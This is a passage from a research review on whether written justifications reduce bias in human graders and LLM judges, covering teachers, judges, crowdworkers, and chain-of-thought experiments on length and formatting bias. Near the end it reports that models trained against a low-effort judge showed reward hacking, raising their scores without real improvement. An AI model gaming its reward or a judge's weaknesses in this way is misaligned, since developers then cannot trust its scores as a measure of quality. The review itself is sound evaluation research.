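The 36 teachers in the preliminary study on accountability also each rated the academic achievement of 16 fictitious pupils, and these results give a less favourable picture of accountability. Pupils' immigration status influenced the ratings of teachers who were not accountable (with a weight of 0.57) but had no reliable influence on those of accountable teachers (0.22). Pupils' behaviour towards other people reliably influenced the ratings of accountable teachers (0.68) but not those of the rest (0.46). Krolak-Schwerdt and colleagues interpret this as a sign that accountable teachers considered the individual child. But treating others well is not academic achievement, so the accountable teachers may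 have replaced one irrelevant consideration with another, much as Tetlock and Boettger's participants treated Robert's tennis as relevant. The study doesn't establish this, because the difference between 0.46 and 0.68 could be due to chance.

Krolak-Schwerdt and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out when people use stereotypes. In one, 24 teachers read descriptions of pupils sentence by sentence. Fifteen sentences suggested a familiar type, such as the best pupil in the class, and a later sentence either fitted that type or contradicted it. Teachers who were not accountable took 260 milliseconds per syllable to read a contradictory sentence and 132 to read a consistent one. Accountable teachers took 155 and 175 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

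The researchers conclude that accountable teachers had not put the pupil into a category, so the sentence had no category to contradict. That is a good sign about stereotyping, but the sentence also conflicted with most of what the teachers had just read about the pupil. If accountable teachers failed to notice contradictions, the result is less encouraging for grading than it looks, because a marker who reads George's 90 extra pears as his total number of pears should notice that this conflicts with the question.

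The results for memory are easier to interpret. Forty teachers read about a pupil who fitted the type "hyperactive child" and another who fitted no type, then wrote down everything they remembered. For the hyperactive child, accountable teachers correctly recalled 32% of the statements, compared with 21% for the others. Of what accountable teachers wrote about this child, 13% had not been in the description, compared with 51% for the others. The two groups did about equally well for the pupil who fitted no type. This agrees with the better recall in Tetlock's murder case and suggests that accountability changes how people read. But the teachers in these two experiments didn't grade anything, and the accountable teachers again had a different task from the others.

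### Work performance and bonuses

Mero and Motowidlo came much closer to an actual justification requirement, since their accountable students had to justify their ratings in writing. The task also resembled a manager's job. In two sessions over two weeks, the students worked through a simulated pile of office paperwork and watched video clips of the four subordinates they had to rate.

The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by choosing the mix of clips. A subordinate who does well in eight clips out of ten, for example, should get a higher rating than one who does well in five. The greater accuracy of the students who wrote justifications is therefore firmer evidence than the lower grades that students gave their own essays in the experiments by Sedikides and colleagues. But an overall gain in accuracy doesn't show which errors the students stopped making, or whether justification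 reduced the influence of any particular irrelevant feature.

Harari and Rudolph (2017), in *The effect of rater accountability on performance ratings*, statistically combined the results of separate studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. An average across such studies can mislead, because accountability can push ratings in opposite directions. If raters who have to face the subordinate add 0.4 points, and an equal number who answer to a critical supervisor subtract 0.4, the average effect is zero even though accountability changed every rating.

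Maske, Sohn and Hirsch (2021), in *How managerial accountability mitigates a halo effect in managers’ ex-post bonus adjustments*, asked 160 business students to play a manager deciding an employee's bonus. The employee had either beaten his targets for sales, market share and profit by 20% on average or missed them by 50%. The students set a provisional bonus based on these results. They then learned that the employee had given a building contract to his brother's firm without getting the three offers that company rules required, and they could cut the bonus by up to half.

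Berger's sales had no bearing on how serious the nepotism was, and the provisional bonus already reflected them. As the halo effect predicts, the students nevertheless punished a successful Berger less and rated him as more moral. They cut his bonus by 23.5%, compared with 37.8% for an unsuccessful Berger, and gave him 2.9 out of 5 for honesty, compassion and trustworthiness, compared with 2.5.

Other students had to explain the final bonus in writing and learned that the company's top management would discuss their explanation. They cut the bonus by 37.7% if Berger was successful and 41.3% if he wasn't, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. They rated Berger's morality 2.7 in both cases.

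Maske and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 270 employees, who had 22 years of work experience on average, though only 28% had management responsibilities. This time a formula set the provisional bonus at €10,000 for every version of Berger. Participants who didn't have to justify their decisions cut the bonus by 24.1% for a successful Berger and 38.5% for an unsuccessful one. Those who did have to justify them cut it by 38.0% and 38.5%. Because a larger and very different sample produced results so close to the earlier ones, this is better evidence than the experiments with teachers.

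The reason the gap closed is less clear. Justification hardly affected the penalty for the unsuccessful Berger, but it made participants much harsher towards the successful one. The case materials described responsible and compliant behaviour as one of the company's main goals, so participants could guess that top management would approve of a severe penalty. They may have conformed to that view, as Corrigan's accountable raters did with a supervisor's negative opinion. The unsuccessful Berger's penalty was already fairly close to the 50% limit, so it had less room to rise. In the online experiment participants could exceed the limit, although the instructions told them not to.

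Participants who had to justify the bonus treated the two versions of Berger more equally, but there was also no correct penalty, so there is no way to tell whether 38% was a more accurate response to the nepotism than 24%. Some people still counted his results in their written explanations. One participant justified the cut by first saying that Berger's missed targets showed little ambition, and only then mentioned the broken rule.

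Maske and colleagues point out that many managers already have to explain bonuses informally. A formal requirement might have less effect in their companies than it had among students who would otherwise have explained nothing.

### Judges and suspects

Maske and colleagues asked for written reasons addressed to a powerful reader, so either the writing or the reader could have closed the gap. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) tested written reasons without naming a reader, in an experiment with 145 serving judges in Zhejiang Province, China. In the case they were given, three men stole a woman's bag containing 80,360 yuan. She chased their motorcycle in her car and hit it, and one of the men died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or an excessive response, and then choose a sentence.

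Some of the judges also read that the woman was a government official, that the money was a bribe, and that a separate trial would deal with it. The bribe should not have affected their view of the chase. The table shows the average sentence in years under three procedures.

| Procedure | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons, then decide | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
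| Wait at least a minute, then decide | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Judges who decided directly gave the corrupt official a sentence nearly three times as long. When Liu asked all the judges how often their feelings about the people in a case influenced their decisions, 73% answered "never" or "only in extreme circumstances".

Writing reasons and a compulsory pause each reduced the gap by about three quarters, so the judges seem to have needed time to think more than they needed to write. The pause takes much less work, although it may be less effective for a tired grader who doesn't use the minute to think. The judges' confidence in their decisions fell from 72% to 64% with written reasons and to 66% with the pause. Hoffmann's participants also became less confident when they justified an estimate, but they had already entered it, whereas Liu's judges could still change their decisions.

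The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each group that decided directly had only about 25 judges, and the difference between the gaps with and without written reasons fell just short of statistical significance. Convictions followed a different pattern from sentences. The bribe raised the conviction rate by 15 percentage points when judges decided directly and by 14 points with the pause. None of these differences in conviction rates was statistically significant.

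Liu asked the judges who wrote reasons to list the arguments for both legitimate and excessive self-defence before they chose a verdict. This forces people to consider the side they are inclined to reject, which simply asking a marker to explain a grade does not. The equivalent for the fruit sum would be to ask the marker for the best reasons to accept 490 and the best reasons to accept 290.

Requiring reasons could also close a gap by making people give less weight to every fact, including those that should count. To test this, Liu gave the same judges a case about a waiter who had stolen from his co-workers. Some judges were told that he had a previous conviction for theft, which is grounds for a longer sentence under Chinese law. The conviction added about a year whether judges decided directly (1.05 years), wrote reasons first (1.01) or waited (0.85), so they had not simply started giving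 everyone similar sentences. However, in this case Liu asked them only why a particular sentence was appropriate, not for arguments on both sides, so the two cases don't test exactly the same requirement.

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), a later version of the research, reports that judges who wrote reasons were significantly less affected by the irrelevant information. It also describes an experiment based on the way some judges leave the writing of opinions to their clerks, in which delegating the reasons strengthened the bias. An employer who requires written justifications should therefore be wary of graders who reach a verdict and let an assistant or a language model write the explanation.

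Giving reasons can also change what a judge considers important. In another of Liu's experiments, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle injured a pedestrian, and the law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Of the judges who wrote their reasons before the verdict, 65% awarded full compensation, compared with 32% of those who wrote them afterwards. Katz and Zamir studied the same tension between rules and fairness in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*. According to Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial decision making*, judges who justified their decisions in writing kept closer to formal legal norms and relied less on their own sense of fairness.

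Whether that is an improvement depends on the rule. A grader who has to write reasons may also keep closer to the marking scheme, which helps when the scheme gives most of the marks for a correct answer. It could do harm when a good answer solves the problem in a way the scheme's author didn't anticipate.

Liu also tested the effect of an audience without changing how the judges gave their reasons. Some of the 52 judges who completed this experiment learned that law students would discuss their decisions and reasoning anonymously. This had no detectable effect. The result is consistent with the finding by Sedikides and colleagues that accountability works by making people identifiable. But the students' lack of authority over the judges could also explain it, and an experiment this small could easily miss a modest effect.

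Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a decision influenced by an irrelevant fact. Good written reasons therefore don't prove that a judge ignored such a fact.

Carbone's experiments on race, in the University of California dissertation *The Promise of Accountability*, had much less encouraging results. Participants read case files on criminal suspects and judged how serious the crime was, whether the suspect was guilty and what the punishment should be. Carbone varied the suspect's race and the kind of accountability.

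In the experiment with college students, the suspect in a drug possession case was either Black or White, and participants were held accountable for either their decision process or the outcome. Carbone found only limited evidence that accountability reduced racial bias, and process accountability did slightly better than outcome accountability.

The next experiment, with adults recruited online, compared a general request for reasons with specific questions about the criteria people had used and how they had weighed them. The specific questions resemble a standardised form for assessing job applicants or exam answers. Participants who didn't have to justify anything showed no bias against the Black suspect and tended to be harsher to the White one. Those who had to give reasons, in either form, didn't share this tendency, and some of them showed limited signs of racial bias in at least one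 of the three cases.

The experiment couldn't show whether accountability reduces the expected bias, because that bias was absent to begin with. The result is also hard to classify. If people without accountability recommend two months more for the White suspect, and people with accountability recommend the same sentence for both, accountability has removed a difference in treatment but has also made Black suspects worse off relative to White ones. If participants were lenient to the Black suspect because they guessed the study's purpose, the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a real Black suspect.

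Carbone's last experiment compared White and Hispanic suspects and also measured participants' implicit bias (associations they may not be aware of). The suspects' race made no clear difference to outcomes in any group, although it was sometimes related to participants' decisions. Carbone concludes that organisations should not assume accountability deals effectively with racial bias, and cites earlier studies in which it made bias between groups worse.

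Differences in who hears the justification may explain some of this disagreement. Williams (2023) studied people who were accountable to a hiring committee and found that the committee's racial composition influenced how they made decisions. Requiring people to justify a choice to "a committee" may therefore have different effects in two companies with the same written policy.

### How the biases compare

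The reductions look large in the experiments that had a clear bias to correct. The gap shrank by about 90% in the teachers' grades for German, by 75% and 97% in the two bonus experiments, and by 74% among Liu's judges who wrote reasons. These figures probably overstate the reduction to expect in new cases, because small experiments give unreliable estimates and journals are more likely to publish the striking ones. Carbone's experiments are not included because they had no stable gap to reduce.

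Stereotypes may also be unusually easy to suppress when people must give reasons, because most people know they can't defend a bad grade with "he is Turkish". Krolak-Schwerdt and colleagues suggest that accountable teachers may have held back a stereotype because using it is socially unacceptable. Likewise, a Chinese judge can't cite an unrelated bribe as grounds for rejecting a claim of self-defence. But a preference for good presentation is socially acceptable, so a marker can openly give it as a reason.

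The halo effect in the bonus experiments is a closer comparison. "He is one of our best people" is a respectable thing to say about a successful employee, yet participants who had to justify themselves didn't let him off more lightly. This suggests accountability can reduce the influence of an irrelevant quality even when people could have mentioned it openly. But the participants also had an obvious reason to be strict, because Berger had broken a rule that anyone could look up. A marker who hasn't noticed the error in the 290 answer has no such reason to mark it down despite its neat equations.

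In all these cases, people already had the information they needed to avoid the bias. The teachers had the boy's test in front of them, the judges knew the law on self-defence, and the students in Mero and Motowidlo's experiment had seen the subordinates at work. These were therefore mostly biases of effort, which Kennedy expected accountability to reduce. The experiments don't show that having to give reasons would help someone who can't tell which of two medical answers is right.

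Accountability affects leniency differently from the other biases. In the German experiment, teachers who were held accountable stopped favouring one boy over the other but were still too generous to both. In Mero and Motowidlo's experiment, accountability made raters more generous when they heard that earlier ratings had been too low. Participants in the bonus experiments became harsher when they had to write to top management. Requiring graders to justify their verdicts can thus make grades fairer between students while moving them all up or down to suit whoever reads the justification, which matters when answers need a certain score to pass.

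Very few of these experiments varied presentation while holding correctness fixed. Those using the essay and the German school tests did, by varying who appeared to have written the work. None compared long and short, formatted and plain, or confident and hesitant versions of the same answer. The experiments on case files, bonuses and criminal trials also held the relevant facts fixed, but they varied a person's race, past results or unrelated misconduct.

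A researcher could adapt the German experiment by giving teachers the same test answers in neat or untidy handwriting and actually requiring some of them to explain their grades, with the task otherwise identical. Half the tests should contain a serious error, for the same reason that Liu included the waiter's previous conviction. Suppose that, without the requirement, neatness improves a grade by 1 point and the error worsens it by 2. If the requirement reduces the effect of neatness to 0.3 and leaves that of the error at 2, it has made teachers less influenced by handwriting but no less sensitive to the error. If the effects fall to 0.3 and 0.6, teachers are giving all the tests similar grades.

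## Written reasons from people who label data

Many people who grade for AI developers are strangers to their employer, unlike teachers, managers and judges, who usually answer to people who know them. These annotators attach labels to examples, such as "relevant" to a web page or "better" to one of two answers. Developers train AI systems on the labels and use them as answer keys in tests. Much of the work goes through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anyone can take on small tasks for a few cents each. The employer often sees only the label, so it may be unable to tell whether a worker read the page or clicked at random.

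Employers usually deal with this by having several people label each example and taking the majority verdict, or by hiding questions with known answers among the rest. They can also ask for a reason in the form of free text, a passage copied from the answer, or scores on a list of criteria. For the fruit sum, a marker could write that the 290 answer miscounts the pears, copy the line with the mistake, or give the answer 0 for accuracy and 5 for layout.

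Free text lets graders make any argument, including one about whichever feature is easiest to put into words, and a program can't easily distinguish a good argument from filler. A program can easily check that a quoted passage appears in the answer, but a quotation can't show what the answer leaves out, and one correct line doesn't prove that the others are correct. Scores on criteria are the easiest to process, but the employer has to decide beforehand what matters.

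### Copying a passage to support a label

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of copied passages on Mechanical Turk. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same experiment in more detail, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

Workers saw a web search, a description of what the searcher wanted, and a web page. They rated the page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In one version of the task they gave only this rating, and in the other they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. Five workers rated each of 700 pages in each version. The researchers compared the ratings with expert judgments, treating each page as either relevant or not and ignoring the copied sentences.

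| Measure | Label only | Label and passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The agreement score is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

Each label cost five cents, with or without a copied passage. One worker who copied a passage was nearly as accurate as five workers who didn't, at a fifth of the price. Together, three workers who copied passages were close to 90% accurate.

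The small difference in time applies only to workers who completed at least 20 tasks. They made up 8% of the workers and produced about half the labels. Even they were slower at first when they had to copy a passage, and they took longer to speed up. An employer who pays by the hour and has many newcomers would therefore pay more for passages than the table suggests. In the 2007 study by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko that introduced the method, marking the supporting phrases in film reviews doubled the time needed. The annotators were one of the researchers and two students, and they had to mark several phrases in each review.

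### More careful workers or fewer careless ones

Having to find a supporting passage may make people read more of the page. It also makes cheating less attractive, because finding a plausible passage for a random label takes about as much work as doing the task properly. McDonnell and colleagues add that workers may fear being caught, since an employer can check a passage quickly. The experiment therefore combined a written reason with some accountability, so it can't show how much each contributed.

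The improvement could also come from careless workers avoiding the task. Workers on Mechanical Turk choose their tasks, and both versions paid the same. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have avoided or abandoned the version with passages because they expected it to take longer, or rushed through it.

Suppose half the labels in the simpler version came from people who guessed at random and were right 50% of the time. The other half came from people who were right 80% of the time, so average accuracy was 65%. If all the guessers left because of the passage requirement, accuracy would rise to 80% without anyone reading more carefully.

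The agreement scores are evidence against half the labels having been guesses. If half had been, two workers would have agreed on at most about 63% of pages, but a kappa of 0.61 means that they agreed on at least 80%. However, the published figures are hard to reconcile. Workers who agreed that often but were right only 65% of the time must have made many of the same mistakes, and a simple majority of five could then have been right on at most about 79% of pages, not the published 84%. The version with passages did better on every measure, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

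Kutlu and colleagues also checked whether the passage version had attracted more experienced workers. They had lost more than half the data by then, but in what remained, the share of experienced workers was similar in both versions. Accuracy was higher with passages among both experienced workers (78.5% against 63%) and the rest (74.7% against 61.5%). Experience is therefore an unlikely explanation for the higher accuracy, but the loss of careless workers could still explain it, since they could have belonged to either group.

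The researchers hadn't yet used the passages to filter out workers when they produced the figures in the table, so filtering can't explain those figures. They filtered in a separate step, on the theory that workers who judge a page correctly tend to copy similar passages. For each page, a program measured how closely each pair of passages matched and set a cutoff by rounding the highest score down to the nearest tenth. If the highest score was 0.87, the program kept only workers whose passage matched somebody else's by at least 0.8. This raised the accuracy of the majority from 92% to 96%. But Kutlu and colleagues report that the same kind of filter lowered accuracy in a 2018 study.

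In grading, such a filter could remove the marker with the best verdict because nobody else found the same evidence. For example, three markers impressed by the boxed 290 might all copy the box, while the only one who noticed the mistake copies the line about the pears.

A passage can also help a second person check the label. In a third version of the task, one worker gave a label and a passage, and four others read both, along with the page, and then confirmed or changed the label. The first worker was wrong on 22% of pages. After the reviews, 4% of labels were wrong, and the reviewers had not changed any correct labels to wrong ones. In a similar pilot task, a worker labelled a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but copied a passage about dogs that needed a new home. The reviewer used the passage to correct the label. A reviewer may be less reliable when the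 reason is a persuasive argument for a wrong verdict, particularly if a machine wrote it.

Free-text justifications have worked less well than copied passages. Kutlu and colleagues describe an experiment by Drapeau and others (2016) in which workers justified their labels, then reconsidered them after seeing an argument for the opposite answer. Accuracy generally improved, but spending the same money on more labels would have produced better results. In a 2017 image-labelling study by Chang and others (not the forecasting researchers), asking for justifications without using them further didn't improve accuracy.

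Free text did not help in the image study, which suggests that writing just any reason is not enough to make people judge more carefully. Copying a passage may work better because workers have to return to the page to do it, whereas they can write a general comment from memory. The tasks and workers also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. None of these experiments measured whether people favoured long or well-formatted material.

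### Screening people by the reasons they write

Meta has used written reasons in its Community Alignment dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta researchers gathered 233,319 comparisons of AI answers from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India during 2025. Annotators chose the best of four answers at each turn of a conversation. They were paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, so writing a reason didn't reduce their hourly pay.

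The annotators first completed ten training conversations and explained every choice in free text. Auditors rated a sample of these explanations as low, medium or high quality. A group of 500 annotators could move on to the main work only when at least 85% of its explanations were medium or high quality. Training also included attention tests in which only one answer had anything to do with the request. If the request was for a school science essay, for example, the other answers might include a recipe and a joke. Anyone who failed two of these tests had to leave.

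During the main work, the researchers asked for written reasons on 28% of annotations. They removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted in the same text or appeared to have used an AI tool to write them. Across all their quality checks, they removed more than 350 people.

These checks can improve the labels by screening out annotators who click at random, even if writing reasons didn't change anybody's verdicts. The annotators who stayed may also have judged more carefully because they expected an audit, but the removals are not evidence of that.

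Screening out careless annotators can raise or lower the measured preference for length, depending on which shortcut they take. Suppose 80 annotators read the answers and have a signed bias score of 0.10 in favour of long ones, while 20 click at random and have a score of zero. If everyone does the same amount of work, the overall score is 0.08, and it rises to 0.10 once screening removes the random clickers. If the 20 careless annotators instead always pick the longest answer to save time, the overall score is 0.28 and falls to 0.10 once screening removes them.

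The way a reason is written may also sway the auditors. An annotator who writes fluently about an answer's clear headings may pass more easily than one who points out an error in a few words, such as "wrong number of pears". All annotators had to write their reasons in English so that the auditors could read them, although 66% of the comparisons were in other languages. An annotator who judged Hindi answers well but wrote weak English could therefore have looked like a poor annotator.

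The project also aimed to record how people's values differ, not to grade correctness, so the researchers instructed annotators to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences. An annotator who chose an answer because they liked long ones was following the instructions. Like votes on LMArena, such choices don't measure accuracy, even when the written reasons are good.

### Scoring criteria or comparing whole answers

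An employer can make reasons more uniform by giving graders a list of criteria to score. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a simple choice between two answers. The researchers recruited 51 lawyers and used 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or finding weaknesses in a court filing. They told an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. They therefore knew which answer was meant to be better.

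On some tasks the lawyers compared pairs of answers, and on others they scored each answer against criteria that legal experts had written for that task. They preferred the intended better answer in 66.9% of comparisons, but scored it higher only 54.2% of the time, where 50% would be chance. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring a single answer took 4.73.

Yang and colleagues found that, on individual criteria that awarded points, answers of different intended quality received the same number of points in about three quarters of cases. Scoring every criterion may have blurred the differences, as evaluating every attribute seemed to do in Wilson and Schooler's study of course choices. But these particular criteria may be at fault, since the experts hadn't written them to detect the differences that the researchers later built into the answers.

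Length makes the advantage of comparisons harder to interpret. The intended better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a grader who always chose the longer answer would have easily beaten the lawyers. To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to make 300 more comparisons. These pairs reused excellent answers the lawyers had judged before, but each weaker answer was a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs.

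Yang and colleagues use a simple model to separate the part of the preference associated with length, L, from the rest, Q:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Half the difference between the two results gives L = 13.3 percentage points. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so about 66% of it was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 44 to 94%. It may also include more than bias, because length can reflect substance and rewriting the weaker answer to be longer may have improved it.

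Under the model, the lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if length favoured neither side. That is much closer to the 54.2% for scoring on criteria, although the two figures come from different sets of answers. A method that ignored length would have looked worse in the original data, because length almost always pointed to the intended better answer. Criterion scoring may have done badly partly for this reason, but the researchers repeated only the comparisons with the lengths reversed, so their results can't show whether criteria keep length from swaying graders. Written comments were optional under both methods, so the experiment also doesn't test what happens when graders must explain a choice.

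None of these projects randomly chose which annotators had to give reasons when comparing AI answers, then compared the two groups' bias towards length or style. Paying annotators by the hour, as Community Alignment did, would suit such a test because they would have less incentive to abandon the slower task of giving reasons. Researchers could include pairs of answers with the same content at different lengths, and count the verdicts of everyone who started, including people who gave poor reasons. If requiring reasons only helps to identify careless annotators, the two groups should show similar bias until researchers start removing people.

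## Chain-of-thought in model judges and its effect on bias

The effect of requiring a justification is easier to isolate in model judges than in human annotators, because the same model can grade the same pairs twice, once with a written analysis and once without. Unlike workers on Mechanical Turk, the model can't avoid the slower version. Any difference between the verdicts must come from the change in instructions or settings, or from chance.

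The judge usually receives a question and two answers, writes an analysis, and then names the better answer or declares a tie. For the fruit sum, a useful analysis would redo the arithmetic and compare the result with both answers. But the judge could also write that the longer answer labels every step and states its result confidently. The analysis can influence the verdict, so its effect on bias depends on what the judge tends to write about.

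### Reasoning from a prompt and reasoning from training

A developer can ask for an analysis in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged, or train it to reason with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. Many recent models learned to reason this way, but mostly by solving problems with checkable answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) that developers of the leading open models usually haven't trained them specifically to judge.

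Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained two Llama models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to judge answers. They used 22,000 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer had failed to reach the correct result. For 17,000 requests from ordinary users, a model produced the worse answer by altering the request and answering the altered version. That answer could therefore be fluent and well organised but respond to the wrong request.

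The judge received 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and nobody graded its analysis. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same pair. Suppose the judge writes eight analyses of the fruit sum and six lead to the correct verdict. The average reward is 0.75, so those six are 0.25 above average and become more likely, while the other two are 0.75 below average and become less likely.

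In one of the six analyses, the judge may have picked the plain answer only because it was short, yet that analysis gets the same reward as one that redid the arithmetic. Training will discourage the judge from favoring short answers only if short answers are often wrong in other pairs. Developers therefore face the same risk as employers who check human graders' results.

After training, the larger judge was correct on 72.9% of pairs in which one answer was objectively right, up from 65.7%. On pairs labelled by human votes, its agreement with the voters hardly changed (65.9% to 66.3%). This pattern would be expected if the judge had learned to check answers, since voters also reward qualities besides correctness. On RM-Bench, a test that combines subtle errors with differences in style, its accuracy rose from 69.5% to 82.7%. These figures compare the trained judge with the original Llama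 model, so they reflect all of the training, not just the reasoning.

Whitehouse and colleagues found that the judges learned to list criteria, write their own answer for comparison, and recheck the two answers. A human grader who expects to be asked for their own total has to do the same.

A reward can also target a bias directly. In one version, the smaller judge was rewarded only if it chose the correct answer in both orders. On pairs with an objectively right answer, the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, while accuracy in a single order stayed about the same. Subtracting points for wrong verdicts, or adding points for putting the analysis in the required format, brought no general improvement.

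*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a similar method for superficial cues. The researchers added cues to pairs of answers and checked that the better answer was still better. They first trained the judge to imitate analyses written by GPT-4o, using 100 examples for each type of bias, then rewarded it for correct verdicts on the altered pairs. A judge that follows the cue loses reward whenever the cue is on the worse answer.

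Training a model to reason about some biases may not help with others. Yin and colleagues tested a small model that other researchers had trained to detect four biases: towards the first answer, the longer answer, the majority's choice and positive wording. The model wrote feedback on the verdicts of three judges, which then reconsidered. With this feedback, all three became less accurate on pairs with misleading formatting, which was absent from the detector's training. The accuracy of the weakest judge, Gemma 4, fell from 91.2% to 88.6%.

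How much a judge reasons can also affect the models trained on its scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained judges to imitate analyses written with low, medium or high effort, then used the judges to train other models. More effort produced better judges. Models trained with the low-effort judge reached high scores sooner but showed more reward hacking, meaning that they improved less than their scores implied. A judge that reasons briefly seems easier to exploit, whether through presentation or some other weakness.

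### Asking for a fuller analysis

Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges, using models available in mid-2025. Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced the preference for formatting most consistently. It lowered the signed bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4, though the bias remained large. If Claude had declared no ties, its scores would mean that it chose the formatted version in about 75% of pairs instead of 84%.

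The fuller analysis did not reduce the preference for length. The table shows each judge's length bias and its agreement with the correct verdicts on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The "short prompt" is the baseline, which asked for a verdict with some reasoning.

| Judge | Length bias, short prompt | Length bias, full analysis | LLMBar, short prompt | LLMBar, full analysis |
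|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 73.4% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 80.0% | 83.0% |

With chain-of-thought, four judges became more favourable to longer answers and one didn't change. Claude and GPT-4o, which had slightly preferred shorter answers, came to prefer longer ones. Each length score comes from only 50 pairs, so the change for any one judge is uncertain, but there is no sign of improvement. None of the other methods reduced length bias in every judge either.

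The longer answers in these pairs averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64, and most of the extra text was filler. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead a judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. Tetlock and Boettger's participants similarly looked for meaning in Robert's tennis. If both answers are equally correct, a judge that compares them carefully finds no error, and it may write about the additional detail because little else distinguishes them.

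That explanation would also fit the better results on LLMBar, where a careful comparison finds a real difference. It fits the formatting pairs less well, because those answers also had the same content, yet the preference for formatting fell. Perhaps a judge that goes through an answer point by point recognizes that headings add no information, but counts extra sentences as extra points.

Claude's gain of 13 percentage points on LLMBar may come partly from declaring fewer ties, which are always wrong on that benchmark. On MT-Bench, a more ordinary set of 400 pairs with human verdicts, Claude declared 98 ties with the short prompt and 14 with the full analysis. People had called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, but Claude's agreement with the human verdicts still rose from 58.0% to 65.2%. The other four judges gained 2 points or less.

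Since even the short prompt asked for some reasoning, this was not a comparison between reasons and no reasons.

### Switching reasoning on and off

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) came closer to that comparison with Qwen 3, a family of open models whose users can switch reasoning on or off. They used the same prompt in both modes. In what the developers call thinking mode, the model wrote out its reasoning before the verdict.

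The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model on four categories of RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The last column shows its accuracy with thinking off but with a rubric, a written list of criteria for each kind of task.

| Category | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking off, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
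| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

Thinking helped most on hard chat questions and reasoning tasks, and used about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Showing the model seven graded examples instead used 7 to 9 times as much and produced less than half the average gain.

The rubric did better on safety, where the judge has to decide, for instance, whether a refusal was justified. The rubrics specified what a proper refusal contains and penalised refusing harmless requests. A judge can't work out an employer's policy by thinking longer. Jayarao and colleagues did not report results for thinking and a rubric together, so the combination may work better than either alone.

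Thinking raised the accuracy of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 64.0% to 83.0% on ordinary chat, but only from 44.5% to 46.6% on hard chat, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Reasoning seems to help only if the model can find the relevant difference, in line with Kennedy's distinction between biases of effort and biases of information.

To test for length bias, the researchers had another model pad the worse answer and counted how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its original verdict. It did so 73.9% of the time without thinking and 83.5% with it. The padded pairs all came from questions with checkable answers, so the judge could consider correctness as well as length.

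Some of that rise may have nothing to do with length. A judge can change its verdict by chance when the prompt changes slightly, and thinking may make its verdicts steadier. Another test, which added an irrelevant sentence about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter, gives a rough idea of this effect. On hard chat questions, thinking raised consistency by 5 points with the irrelevant sentence (84.1% to 89.1%) and by 12 points with the padding (59.5% to 71.9%). Thinking therefore seems to have reduced length bias on these questions as well as making the verdicts steadier.

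The pattern was reversed on the reasoning tasks. Consistency rose by 12 points with the irrelevant sentence (84.4% to 96.6%) and by only 7 with the padding (88.3% to 95.1%), so the second improvement could come entirely from steadier verdicts. The comparison is approximate because the two tests didn't use exactly the same questions.

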